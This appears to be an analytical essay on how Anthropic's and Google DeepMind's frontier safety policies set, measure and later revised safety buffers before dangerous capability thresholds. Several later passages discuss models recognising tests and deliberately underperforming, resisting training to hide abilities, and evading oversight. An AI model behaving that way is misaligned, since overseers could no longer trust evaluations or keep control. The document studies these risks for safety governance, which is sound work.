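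That is the worst case if the tests work. The first test above the trigger point could fall between 100 and 400 units, but it would typically fall near 200, leaving a threefold buffer.

The remainder also had to cover the time spent on testing, because Anthropic intended to keep training while it ran evaluations. On a fixed set of chips, compute grows in proportion to time, so a training run that took 60 days to reach 400 units would reach 600 after another 30 days. Anthropic later set a target of about a month for testing a model and deciding what to do, which would use all the available time in this example.

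The scheme has much less room for a test that fails to trigger when it should. If the tests at 396 units fail this way, the next compute-based test comes at 1,584 units. That is 16 times the compute at the last test that was right not to trigger, and 2.6 times the threshold. If the missed test came at 110 units, the next would come at 440, still below the threshold. But any miss above 150 units leads to an overshoot, and if tests are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of misses are above 150. The three-monthly tests gave Anthropic another chance to catch the mistake, provided that they came in time and did not also fail to trigger.

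Even a competently run evaluation could fail to raise the alarm when it should. For self-replication, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, each of which should take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a simple worm that would spread to poorly protected machines on a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of the five. Anthropic chose one success in ten because it expected developers could easily improve a model with a 10 percent success rate. But a model with exactly that rate has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten tries. If it has the same rate on every task and the results are independent, it sets off the alarm only about 77 percent of the time.

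### Improvements after training

A model can also become more capable after its training ends, when somebody finds a better way to use it. Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such gains in a December 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which Anthropic's later policies link to. They reviewed published techniques of five kinds: tool use, prompting methods, software built around the model, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. For each, they estimated a "compute-equivalent gain", which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

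Most of the techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute by more than 5x, and some as much as increasing it by more than 20x. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. One typical technique could therefore use up the remaining factor of 1.5, or even most of the original 6x. The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' benchmark results. A technique that helps greatly with arithmetic may do nothing for biology, and gains from several techniques may overlap.

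Anthropic had allowed for part of this. It required testers to use the best elicitation techniques they knew, and it counted a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost could make it dangerous. The buffer had to cover only techniques that nobody had found by the time of the test or that testers had failed to apply.

A newer figure, for the yearly rate, appears in a footnote to the 2024 policy. Anthropic put the average growth in effective compute from 2018 to early 2024 at about 35x a year, as the product of three factors:

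4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better training algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

It took the first two from outside estimates and called the third informal. At a growth rate of 35x a year, the entire 6x buffer covers about six months of progress, and the remaining factor of 1.5 covers about six weeks.

Only the 3x for improvements after training affects a model already in use. At that rate, a model at 400 units rises by a factor of 1.3 in three months, to about 530 units, which is still below 600. In six months it rises by a factor of 1.7, to about 690. By Anthropic's own later estimate, retesting every three months was just frequent enough, if nothing else went wrong. Anthropic adopted six-month retesting in the same document as that estimate. This would have been too infrequent for the 6x buffer, but Anthropic had given up the buffer by then.

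### How anyone could know that a test triggers 6x early

To set such a trigger properly, a developer would run the tests on models of different sizes and fit a curve of score against effective compute. It would then find the point on the curve where a model becomes dangerous, divide the compute at that point by six, and use the score at that lower compute as the trigger. Anthropic could fit the curve with the models it had, but it could not locate the danger point because no model at the threshold existed.

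Both ends of Anthropic's margin were uncertain in 2023. The highest biosafety levels apply to existing pathogens that scientists have studied, but Anthropic acknowledged that the higher AI levels "represent systems that have never been built before", and compared the work to building an aeroplane while flying it. Measuring the models it already had was also a problem, because it said it is "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". In the weapons laboratories' terms, Anthropic gave a figure for the margin, M, but none for the uncertainty, U.

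The self-replication test was only loosely connected to the 6x buffer. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the pass mark of 50 percent of tasks to implement the safety buffer, but it gave no calculation linking half of the tasks to one sixth of the compute. With only five tasks, the score also could not have been precise. Anthropic had not yet published any tests for biological and other weapons.

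Anthropic also planned for tests that triggered too early. If a test triggered before the required security was ready, staff would pause training and investigate. If they concluded that the buffer was larger than 6x and the model was not close to the next level, they could write new tests, update the policy with the board's approval and resume training. This was sensible, since a test that triggers far too early is of little use. But the investigators would also have no model at the threshold to compare with, and they would be working while an expensive training run stood idle. If the tests triggered too late and a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to it, and its leaders would decide whether to delete it.

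A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that its tests in one domain, which it did not name, had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer. It explained that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late.

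If ability rises steadily with compute, a model at one sixth of the threshold should show clear signs of the dangerous ability, and a rough trigger may be good enough. If ability rises suddenly, as output does at the cliff in the weapons laboratories' gates, a model at that level may look harmless, and even a precise 6x buffer would give no warning. Still, stating a number was useful because the reviewers could not have reported a shortfall against an unspecified buffer.

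### From a number to an argument

Anthropic changed each part of the rule between 2023 and 2026.

| Version | Buffer | Assessment | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | 6x | Every 4x, and every three months | Pause training if the next level's security is not ready |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | "Sufficiently far" from the threshold | After 4x, or six months of other improvements | Pause training of comparable or stronger models until security is ready |
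| 3.0, February 2026 | No set distance | Risk report every three to six months | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer because evaluation science was not mature enough "to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It called such predictions an aspirational goal. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods.

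Under Anthropic's first policy, training continued unless a test result triggered a stop. The second policy replaced the compute buffer with a requirement that staff show a model was unlikely to reach a threshold before the next round of tests, barring surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. Staff also had to forecast informally how much the model's results would improve by then. If they could not make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, which moved the burden of proof to the developer. Anthropic foresaw long periods in which it could neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule it out, and this happened with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

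In this respect version 2.0 was stricter than the rule it replaced, because uncertainty now counted against the model. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided what counted as "sufficiently far". The 4x interval between tests also no longer had a buffer. Staff might clear a model at 590 units when the threshold was 600, and the next compute-based test would by default come at 2,360, almost four times the threshold. A footnote let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than 4x when a model was just below the threshold. This is better than a fixed interval because it shortens the step as the margin shrinks, but it was optional.

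Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the interval of 4x or six months in version 2.1 and in version 2.2, released two months later. In version 2.1, though, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below, which was meant to ensure that there would always be a next threshold to measure from. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

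Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, removed the 4x interval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term "effective compute" only in its record of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. For certain models it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so.

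Anthropic said that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but staff could not tell whether they had passed it. A company that is unsure about its own models also cannot easily persuade governments or competitors to act. By May 2026, Anthropic had made three further revisions, ending with version 3.3. They included a clearer threshold for AI research, but none of the changes Anthropic lists restores the buffer or the 4x interval.

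### The commitment to pause

A buffer is useful only if the developer stops when a model enters it. Anthropic committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

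Version 2.0 gave Anthropic more flexibility by allowing interim measures that offered the same assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers or moving the model to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete it, and would not train an equally capable one until its security was ready. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

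In version 3.0, that exception became the general approach. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to carrying out the second list by itself. It argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one becomes less able to do safety research and influence policy. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements by itself, citing a finding by the research institute RAND that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

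Two situations still require a delay, and both concern models able to automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and it must delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

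The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the critics, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He treats the change as a question of trust. He also reports the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made those commitments and advocated the rewrite. Karnofsky thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. The change also matters outside Anthropic because policies of this type have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

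Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals reach the same ability a few months later. But competition was already intense in 2023, and a promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep. The new conditions are also difficult to apply because they require clear or strong evidence about what competitors have built and how well they protect it. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether the conditions are met. The old rule required knowledge only of Anthropic's own models and safeguards, which was already hard to obtain.

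Anthropic can still stop voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He announced in the same essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under the 2023 policy, an outsider who knew the test results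 could have worked out when a pause should begin and what would end it, but Version 3.0 doesn't tie either decision to a measured distance from a threshold.

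## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also chose a factor of six for its first safety policy, but used it to describe how early its tests should give warning. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, defined capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". Each is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm by a particular route. The company also planned "early warning evaluations", and wanted to be confident that a model would pass them before coming within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model after its main training run.

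### A forecast instead of a fixed distance

Anthropic had aimed for a trigger at 6x less effective compute than the next level, while Google DeepMind limited only how late the alert could come. If a critical level lies at 600 units of effective compute, a test that models first pass at 100 units meets Google DeepMind's standard, and so does one they first pass at 10.

Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it, because staff can infer from a failure that the model is still more than 6x short of the critical level, while after a pass the critical level might be 6x or 60x away. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a model does not set off the alert, staff assume that no model they develop before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

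The forecast fails if the tests are harder than staff believe, so that models first pass them close to the critical level, or if models improve unusually fast before the next test. Google DeepMind had no model at a critical level to study, so it was no better able than Anthropic to check whether the tests were too hard. But its wording allowed staff who were unsure where a critical level lay to choose easier tests and accept more false alarms.

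Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every 6x in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. That interval was as long as the minimum buffer, so most of the warning could be gone before the next test. If models first pass the tests at 100 units of effective compute and the critical level is 600, a model at 99 units could fail, and the next round would come at 594, 1 percent below the critical level. With Anthropic's 4x interval, the critical level would still have been 1.5 times the compute at the next test. Easier tests would also help. If models first passed at 50 units, the worst case would be a failure at 49 and an alarm at 294, about half the critical level. The company estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, so one new model could cover the whole interval.

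If an alarm came before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as writing "more precise" early warning tests.

### The numbers disappear

Google DeepMind dropped the 6x and three-month testing intervals less than nine months after setting them. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, introduced the term "alert threshold" for a result showing that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company gave no figure for the buffer and promised to test its strongest models "regularly".

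| Version | When the alert should come | When tests take place | If the model still seems distant from the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Before the model is within 6x or three months | Every 6x, and every three months of fine-tuning | No separate provision |
| 2.0, February 2025 | When the model may reach the level before the next tests | "Regularly" | Add further assessments |
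| 3.0, September 2025 | When the model may reach the level before the next assessment | First outside release, then after material improvements | Add further assessments |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | First outside release, then after improvements that could undermine the case for safety | May change the alert threshold |

There is a good argument for defining the buffer by the next test, because a buffer that has to last until then should grow with the pace of improvement, whereas a fixed 6x becomes too small if models start to improve faster. Since version 2.0 the company has said that it may test more often, or adjust the alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer inadequate. But outsiders cannot check a buffer whose size depends on the company's private forecast and the date of its next assessment, especially when that date depends on when the company decides to release something.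 They could have compared a 6x rule with estimates of training compute.

The response to an alert also changed. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said that it might pause deployment or further development until it had adequate safeguards. The matching passage in version 3.0 (2025) no longer mentions a pause and instead lists conditions under which a model at a critical level is acceptable. Staff may consider whether other companies' public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since another release would then add little risk. As in Anthropic's later policy, the decision depends partly on what competitors do.

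Alert thresholds also became less tied to test scores. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed the alert for AI research to rest on the company's own experience of using its models. In version 3.1 (2026), any alert threshold may draw on expert assessments and other information alongside test results. This can make an alert more sensitive, because experts may notice something that a test misses, but it also makes it harder to establish afterwards whether a model crossed the threshold.

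### Tracked levels

Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" below some of the critical capability levels. A tracked level marks a lesser danger in its own right, unlike an alert threshold, which warns that a model may soon become dangerous. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model reaches the tracked level if its help creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the change as tracking some risks earlier.

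The other tracked level covers a model that understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Version 2.0 used almost the same description for a critical level. Version 3.0 called its misalignment levels exploratory and attached no conditions to them, so moving the description to a lower level did not relax that version's requirements. A model that reaches the tracked level now needs periodic risk assessments. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

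Google DeepMind has not set a tracked level for cyberattacks, so there is no formal step between the cyber alert and the critical level. As of July 2026, it listed no version later than 3.1. Its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon still used both tracked and critical levels.

### The cyber alert

The cyber alert has been active longest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it and that staff confirmed each time that the model was below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert in November 2025.

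The main test has 50 capture-the-flag challenges, 12 of them hard enough to challenge an experienced security professional. Each hard challenge covers one difficult step in an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. The model can run commands and Python scripts and search the web. Testers give it 10 to 200 attempts, and one success is enough. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It found unintended shortcuts on two of those, but experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have solved both without them, and counted both.

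Whether a model solves a challenge depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of its attempts has a 98 percent chance of solving a challenge in 200 attempts but only an 18 percent chance in 10. Testers chose the number of attempts based on the model and the challenge's difficulty, so part of any difference between two models' results could come from that choice. Allowing many attempts is still the right choice for a warning, because an attacker can also keep trying.

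Google DeepMind had expected these challenges to become too easy for models and had commissioned a harder set. In these, the model must carry out a whole attack by exploring a network, breaking in, mapping what is inside and then breaking in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 harder challenges. Staff cited this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

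Zero out of 13 is useful evidence, but it leaves room for doubt. If a model could solve a fifth of all such challenges, and results were independent, it would still fail all 13 about 5 percent of the time. An end-to-end score also doesn't show partial progress, since a model that completes three of four stages scores the same as one that completes none. Publishing the stage each attempt reached would show how quickly models were approaching a full attack.

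In discussing these results, Google DeepMind does not state what score triggers the alert. Gemini 2.5 models had already reached the alert, which suggests a threshold of 6 challenges or fewer if the alert was based on this test. But the company writes that solving 11 challenges took Gemini 3 Pro over the threshold, which suggests that it is above 6. Google DeepMind may have changed the threshold when it revised its policy in September, or it may have based the earlier alert on other tests that it has since retired.

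Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold again in February 2026. Google DeepMind reported that the model's cyber abilities had increased since Gemini 3 Pro but remained below the critical level. It did not give a score. The model did considerably worse in its slower "Deep Think" mode once testers accounted for the cost of the extra computation.

Once the cyber alert had fired, Google DeepMind could no longer conclude from the absence of an alert that the next model would be safe. Staff had to show separately that each new model was below the critical level, so they did additional cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company also kept safeguards in place. These responses were sensible, but they relied on measuring how far the model currently was from danger, which the early warning was supposed to make less urgent.

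### The CBRN alert and Gemini 4

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also set off the CBRN alert. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The company's results for Gemini 3 Pro include no alert score for this domain either. Experts make an overall judgement based on the results of multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and specialists' attempts to extract dangerous help.

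Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, although it was a newer model and did significantly better on a set of biology research questions, particularly those about cloning. It showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Google DeepMind had revised its policy between the two models. A model met the old critical level if it would substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new level requires additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

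Google DeepMind considers the revised policy better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may be right. Deep Think's answers might have been scientifically impressive but of little use to an attacker. Still, the alert stopped without any reported drop in ability. The company kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, which limited the consequences if the new calibration was wrong.

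Google withheld its next-generation model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public when it announced the model in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of it. The report's CBRN assessment also considers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Such underperformance could prevent an early warning, because staff treat a failed test as evidence that the model is still some distance from the danger threshold.

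### Why a crossing is hard to judge

Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it includes a "safety margin" when deciding whether a model may have reached a critical level, to allow for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of the threats. If staff cannot rule out that a model has reached the level, they label it accordingly and apply safeguards. The alert threshold instead allows for growth in capabilities before the next assessment. The company gives no size for either allowance.

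Much of the error comes from estimating how much harm an ability would cause. For cyberattacks, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. It divided each into seven phases, asked one or two experts what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of the work AI could foreseeably automate. Version 2.0 had defined the critical level as a tenfold or greater reduction in the attacker's costs. The later definition, "additional expected harm at severe scale", is closer to what matters, but staff must now also estimate how many more attacks cheaper methods would cause and how much damage those attacks would do.

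Biology has even less historical data to draw on, so Google DeepMind calls its harm estimates there highly uncertain. Alongside its written tests, it considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory tasks with AI help or with the internet alone. The trial is much better evidence of real assistance than the written tests, but it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so staff still had to judge how far the results applied to its successor.

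Attackers may also work harder to get dangerous abilities out of a model than Google DeepMind does when testing it, so the company says its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than its own staff.

### Changing the threshold after an alert

Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model set off an alert but still seemed far from the critical level, Google DeepMind could add assessments. Under version 3.1, it may also update the alert threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate" if staff judge that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

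A developer needs some rule of this kind. The 2024 design favoured tests that models would pass early, so false alarms were always likely. Once Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, staff could learn little about later models from the same test. An alert that every new model sets off doesn't help staff decide which models need closer attention, and they may begin to ignore it. Replacing an easy test with a harder one can make the alert useful again.

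The objection is that the company re-estimates its own margin just when a high estimate would let it proceed. Staff may involve outside experts "as needed", but the clause does not require an outsider to agree. Even an honest mistake would both clear the present model and leave the next one without a timely warning. Suppose staff set an alert at 100 units because they believe the critical level is 600. A model at 150 sets it off. They then decide that the critical level is 3,000 and move the alert to 500. If they are right, the buffer is still 6x. If the first estimate was right, the new alert is only a factor of 1.2 below the critical level, and with tests at every 6x increase, the next test would come at 900, past the critical level. The weapons laboratories faced a similar problem when one error in their computer codes could affect both ends of a margin.

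Published evidence could help outsiders tell whether a revision is justified or just convenient. The most useful evidence would be the alert score for each test, published before the company tests the model. Google DeepMind has not published one even for AI research, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, compared with 1 for a human-written solution, and still fell below the alert. The company could also publish the score on the harder test that would trigger the new alert, and explain why a model should reach that score before it reaches the critical level.

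It would also help if Google DeepMind ran old and new models on both the old and new tests. If Gemini 2.5 Deep Think no longer set off the CBRN alert under the revised policy, outsiders would know that the calibration had changed. If it still did, they would want to know what made Gemini 3 Pro less dangerous. Because an alert threshold is a forecast, the company could also state how far it expects the next model to advance and later publish how far it actually advanced. A series of accurate forecasts would support its judgement that a model is far from the danger threshold, while repeated underestimates would be a reason to lower the alert thresholds.

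On this evidence, the cyber case is the stronger of the two. Google DeepMind began developing harder challenges before the old ones stopped being useful, published the result of zero out of 13, and kept treating the alert as active. In the CBRN case, it changed the definition of the danger and reported that the alert no longer applied, but published no score for comparing the two models under the same definition.

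## Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's risk reports: when a margin cannot be shown

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to a new model called Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for CBRN weapons. It had not found that the model was dangerous, but its policy required the same response in either case. Anthropic applied the safeguards while the doubt remained, whereas Google DeepMind resolved a similar doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with further analysis.

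### What Anthropic had to show

Under the Anthropic policy that took effect that month, a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To keep a model under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. They needed a convincing account of all the important ways attackers might use the model. They also needed tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills, and an explanation of why it scored as it did. Testers had to use versions without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and to try as hard as a realistic attacker would.

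The case also had to include some headroom, because in the months after a test a customer might modify the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or a thief might copy it and improve it elsewhere. Anthropic conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

A gap in any part of this case could trigger the stronger safeguards. A model with a 10 percent chance of being over the threshold could get the same treatment as one with a 60 percent chance, so an outsider can't infer from the safeguards how close Claude Opus 4 was. The rule makes sense because missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths, whereas unnecessary ones are expensive (Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees) and may block legitimate questions from scientists. Los Alamos reasoned similarly about warheads when it set the limits of each gate where the convincing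 evidence ended.

After the decision, Anthropic still had to show that Claude Opus 4 was well below the next CBRN threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes that already have expert teams. ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It is not meant to stop either a state that singles out Anthropic or the ten or so other groups with comparable resources. The policy leaves these attackers out because it assumes the model will be of little use to them, and further tests had to confirm that.

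### A trial as a margin calculation

Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4 included a trial that compared people who had the model with people who did not. Such a trial can leave it unclear whether there is a safety margin, even when it produces a measured number to compare with a limit chosen in advance. An example with invented figures shows how.

Suppose ten people attempt a written task using only the internet, and ten others attempt it using the internet and a model. Graders score every answer out of 100 without knowing which group it came from. The average score is 30 without the model and 60 with it, each with a standard error of 6 points, so the model doubled the score. The developer decided beforehand that tripling it would be concerning, so the margin, M, is 3 − 2 = 1.

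If the average for the group without the model is wrong by 6 points, the true ratio is about 1.7 or 2.5 instead of 2. The same error in the average for the group with the model changes the ratio only to 1.8 or 2.2. Careless measurement of what people can do unaided would therefore distort the ratio more than careless measurement of what they can do with help. Combining the two errors by root-sum-square gives an uncertainty, U, of about 0.45, and a confidence ratio of 2.2.

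That calculation treats the concerning level of 3 as exact, but the level is a guess about how much help on a written task would matter in a real attempt. If experts could defend any level between 2 and 4, it is uncertain by 1 in either direction, which is more than twice the error from the trial.

| People in each group | Uncertainty from the trial | Uncertainty in the concerning level | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|
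| 10 | 0.45 | None | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Even with unlimited participants, the ratio would rise only to 1. A larger trial can't reduce the decisive uncertainty, which is about where the danger begins.

Test scores are also hard to convert into a safety margin. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and the model doubles the chance of success at each one, the chance of completing the project rises by a factor of 1,024. But if the project also has a step that needs manual skill the model cannot supply, the chance of completing it may hardly rise. A doubled average score on a written task is compatible with both cases.

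The threshold for Claude Opus 4 was hard to test because of its wording. "Significantly help" covers every step from a basic technical education to a weapon in use, and no safe trial can cover all of them. Anthropic's rule made this problem manageable because staff only had to recognise that they could not show the model to be clearly below the danger threshold, without having to say where that threshold was.

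### Failing an easier task

A developer can also make an "inability argument", a kind of safety case that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Safety Cases*. The developer claims that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction.

Testing the dangerous act itself would be reckless, so a red team, which plays the attacker, designs safe substitutes called proxy tasks. Any system unable to do these tasks must also be unable to carry out the attack. Clymer and colleagues recommend including component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task to show a "margin of safety". In their example of a cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest task the system can do and an autonomous attack on a real target.

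The easier tasks matter because failure on the whole-attack challenges alone might suggest too wide a margin. Gemini 3 Pro failed all of those challenges but solved almost all the hard single-step ones. By the standard of Clymer and colleagues, a developer could claim only the distance between doing most of the steps separately and doing them all in sequence. A model that also failed the single steps would have a much wider margin.

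If every system able to carry out the attack could also do the easier task, and this model can't do the easier task, then it can't carry out the attack. This argument works best when the easier task is a step that no attacker can avoid. It is less reliable when the task only seems easier to people, because different things are hard for models. Language models that could write working programs have miscounted the letters in a word, so failing a simple task is weak evidence that a model would fail a harder one that does not depend on it.

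A red team's failure is also weak evidence about attacks it has not imagined. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will always miss some attacks, and ask developers to show that the team is about as good at finding strategies as the people and AI systems it stands in for. The weapons laboratories had the same difficulty with failure modes that nobody had put on the watch list. A wide margin provides some protection, since an unexpected method would have to make up the whole distance between the easy task and the dangerous one.

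Success at an easier task removes one reason for thinking a model safe, though it doesn't prove the model dangerous. Anthropic reached this point with its quick biology tests. Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but rate them weak on scalability. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a major economy would probably also have some dangerous abilities.

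Once a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, it can argue that its safeguards would stop an attack. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. The developer must also keep the model secure, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards. Anthropic made roughly this change of argument with Claude Opus 4, since the ASL-3 standard combines defences against misuse with defences against theft. But users and the model itself must still be unable to get past the safeguards, so the developer needs another margin, between what they can do and what it would take to defeat the safeguards.

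### When a test understates ability

Both kinds of argument fail if the model is more capable than its scores indicate, which can happen when elicitation is weak. To reduce this risk, Clymer and colleagues propose training the model on demonstrations of people performing the proxy tasks. If the model still fails, that is better evidence that it can't do the tasks than a failure after ordinary prompting. They consider it less informative when reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, produces no improvement, because the model may never have tried the approach that would have worked.

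Training on demonstrations can also miss an ability if there are too few examples, the training goes wrong, or the model can do the task by a method the demonstrators did not use. Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training to hide what it can do. They say researchers do not yet understand well when the method works.

Users will also find better ways to use the model after the test. A developer can withdraw its own service if a new technique makes the model dangerous, but it cannot recall a stolen or openly released copy. For those copies, the original margin has to cover everything people later learn to do with the model.

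A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and the effect depends on what the test measures. Recognition alone can spoil a test of behaviour, such as whether a model follows rules when it could break them, because the model may behave better when it seems to be observed. To spoil a test of ability, the model must also deliberately underperform. METR (2026) raised the problem with behaviour tests in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests, which look for aims or behaviour that the developers did not intend.

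Repeating a test does not remove this kind of error. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of problems, but recognises the test on four attempts out of five and then deliberately fails. Testers will measure a success rate of 10 percent. A thousand more attempts would make that estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the true figure of 50 percent. If testers instead counted a problem as solved when the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, they would measure about 45 percent. This works only if the model sometimes fails to recognise the test. If it recognised the test every time, it would score zero regardless of the number of attempts.

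Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance both lower a model's measured score, so writing a score of 10 percent as "10, plus or minus 5" would be misleading. In QMU terms, the allowance for uncertainty has to extend upwards, and testers have no agreed way of deciding how far.

### The argument from limited ability

Anthropic's risk reports apply similar reasoning to a different danger, misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The relevant ability here is causing serious harm without people noticing in time to stop it.

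Anthropic has treated limited ability as a central reason for reassurance since its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). In that report, limited ability gave strong reassurance only about harms that would require the model to work reliably for a long time and avoid detection. In the Claude Opus 4.6 report that METR reviewed, Anthropic still argued from inability, pointing in part to the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. But the next round of training may make an unreliable model reliable, and developers work hard to achieve this because customers want reliable models.

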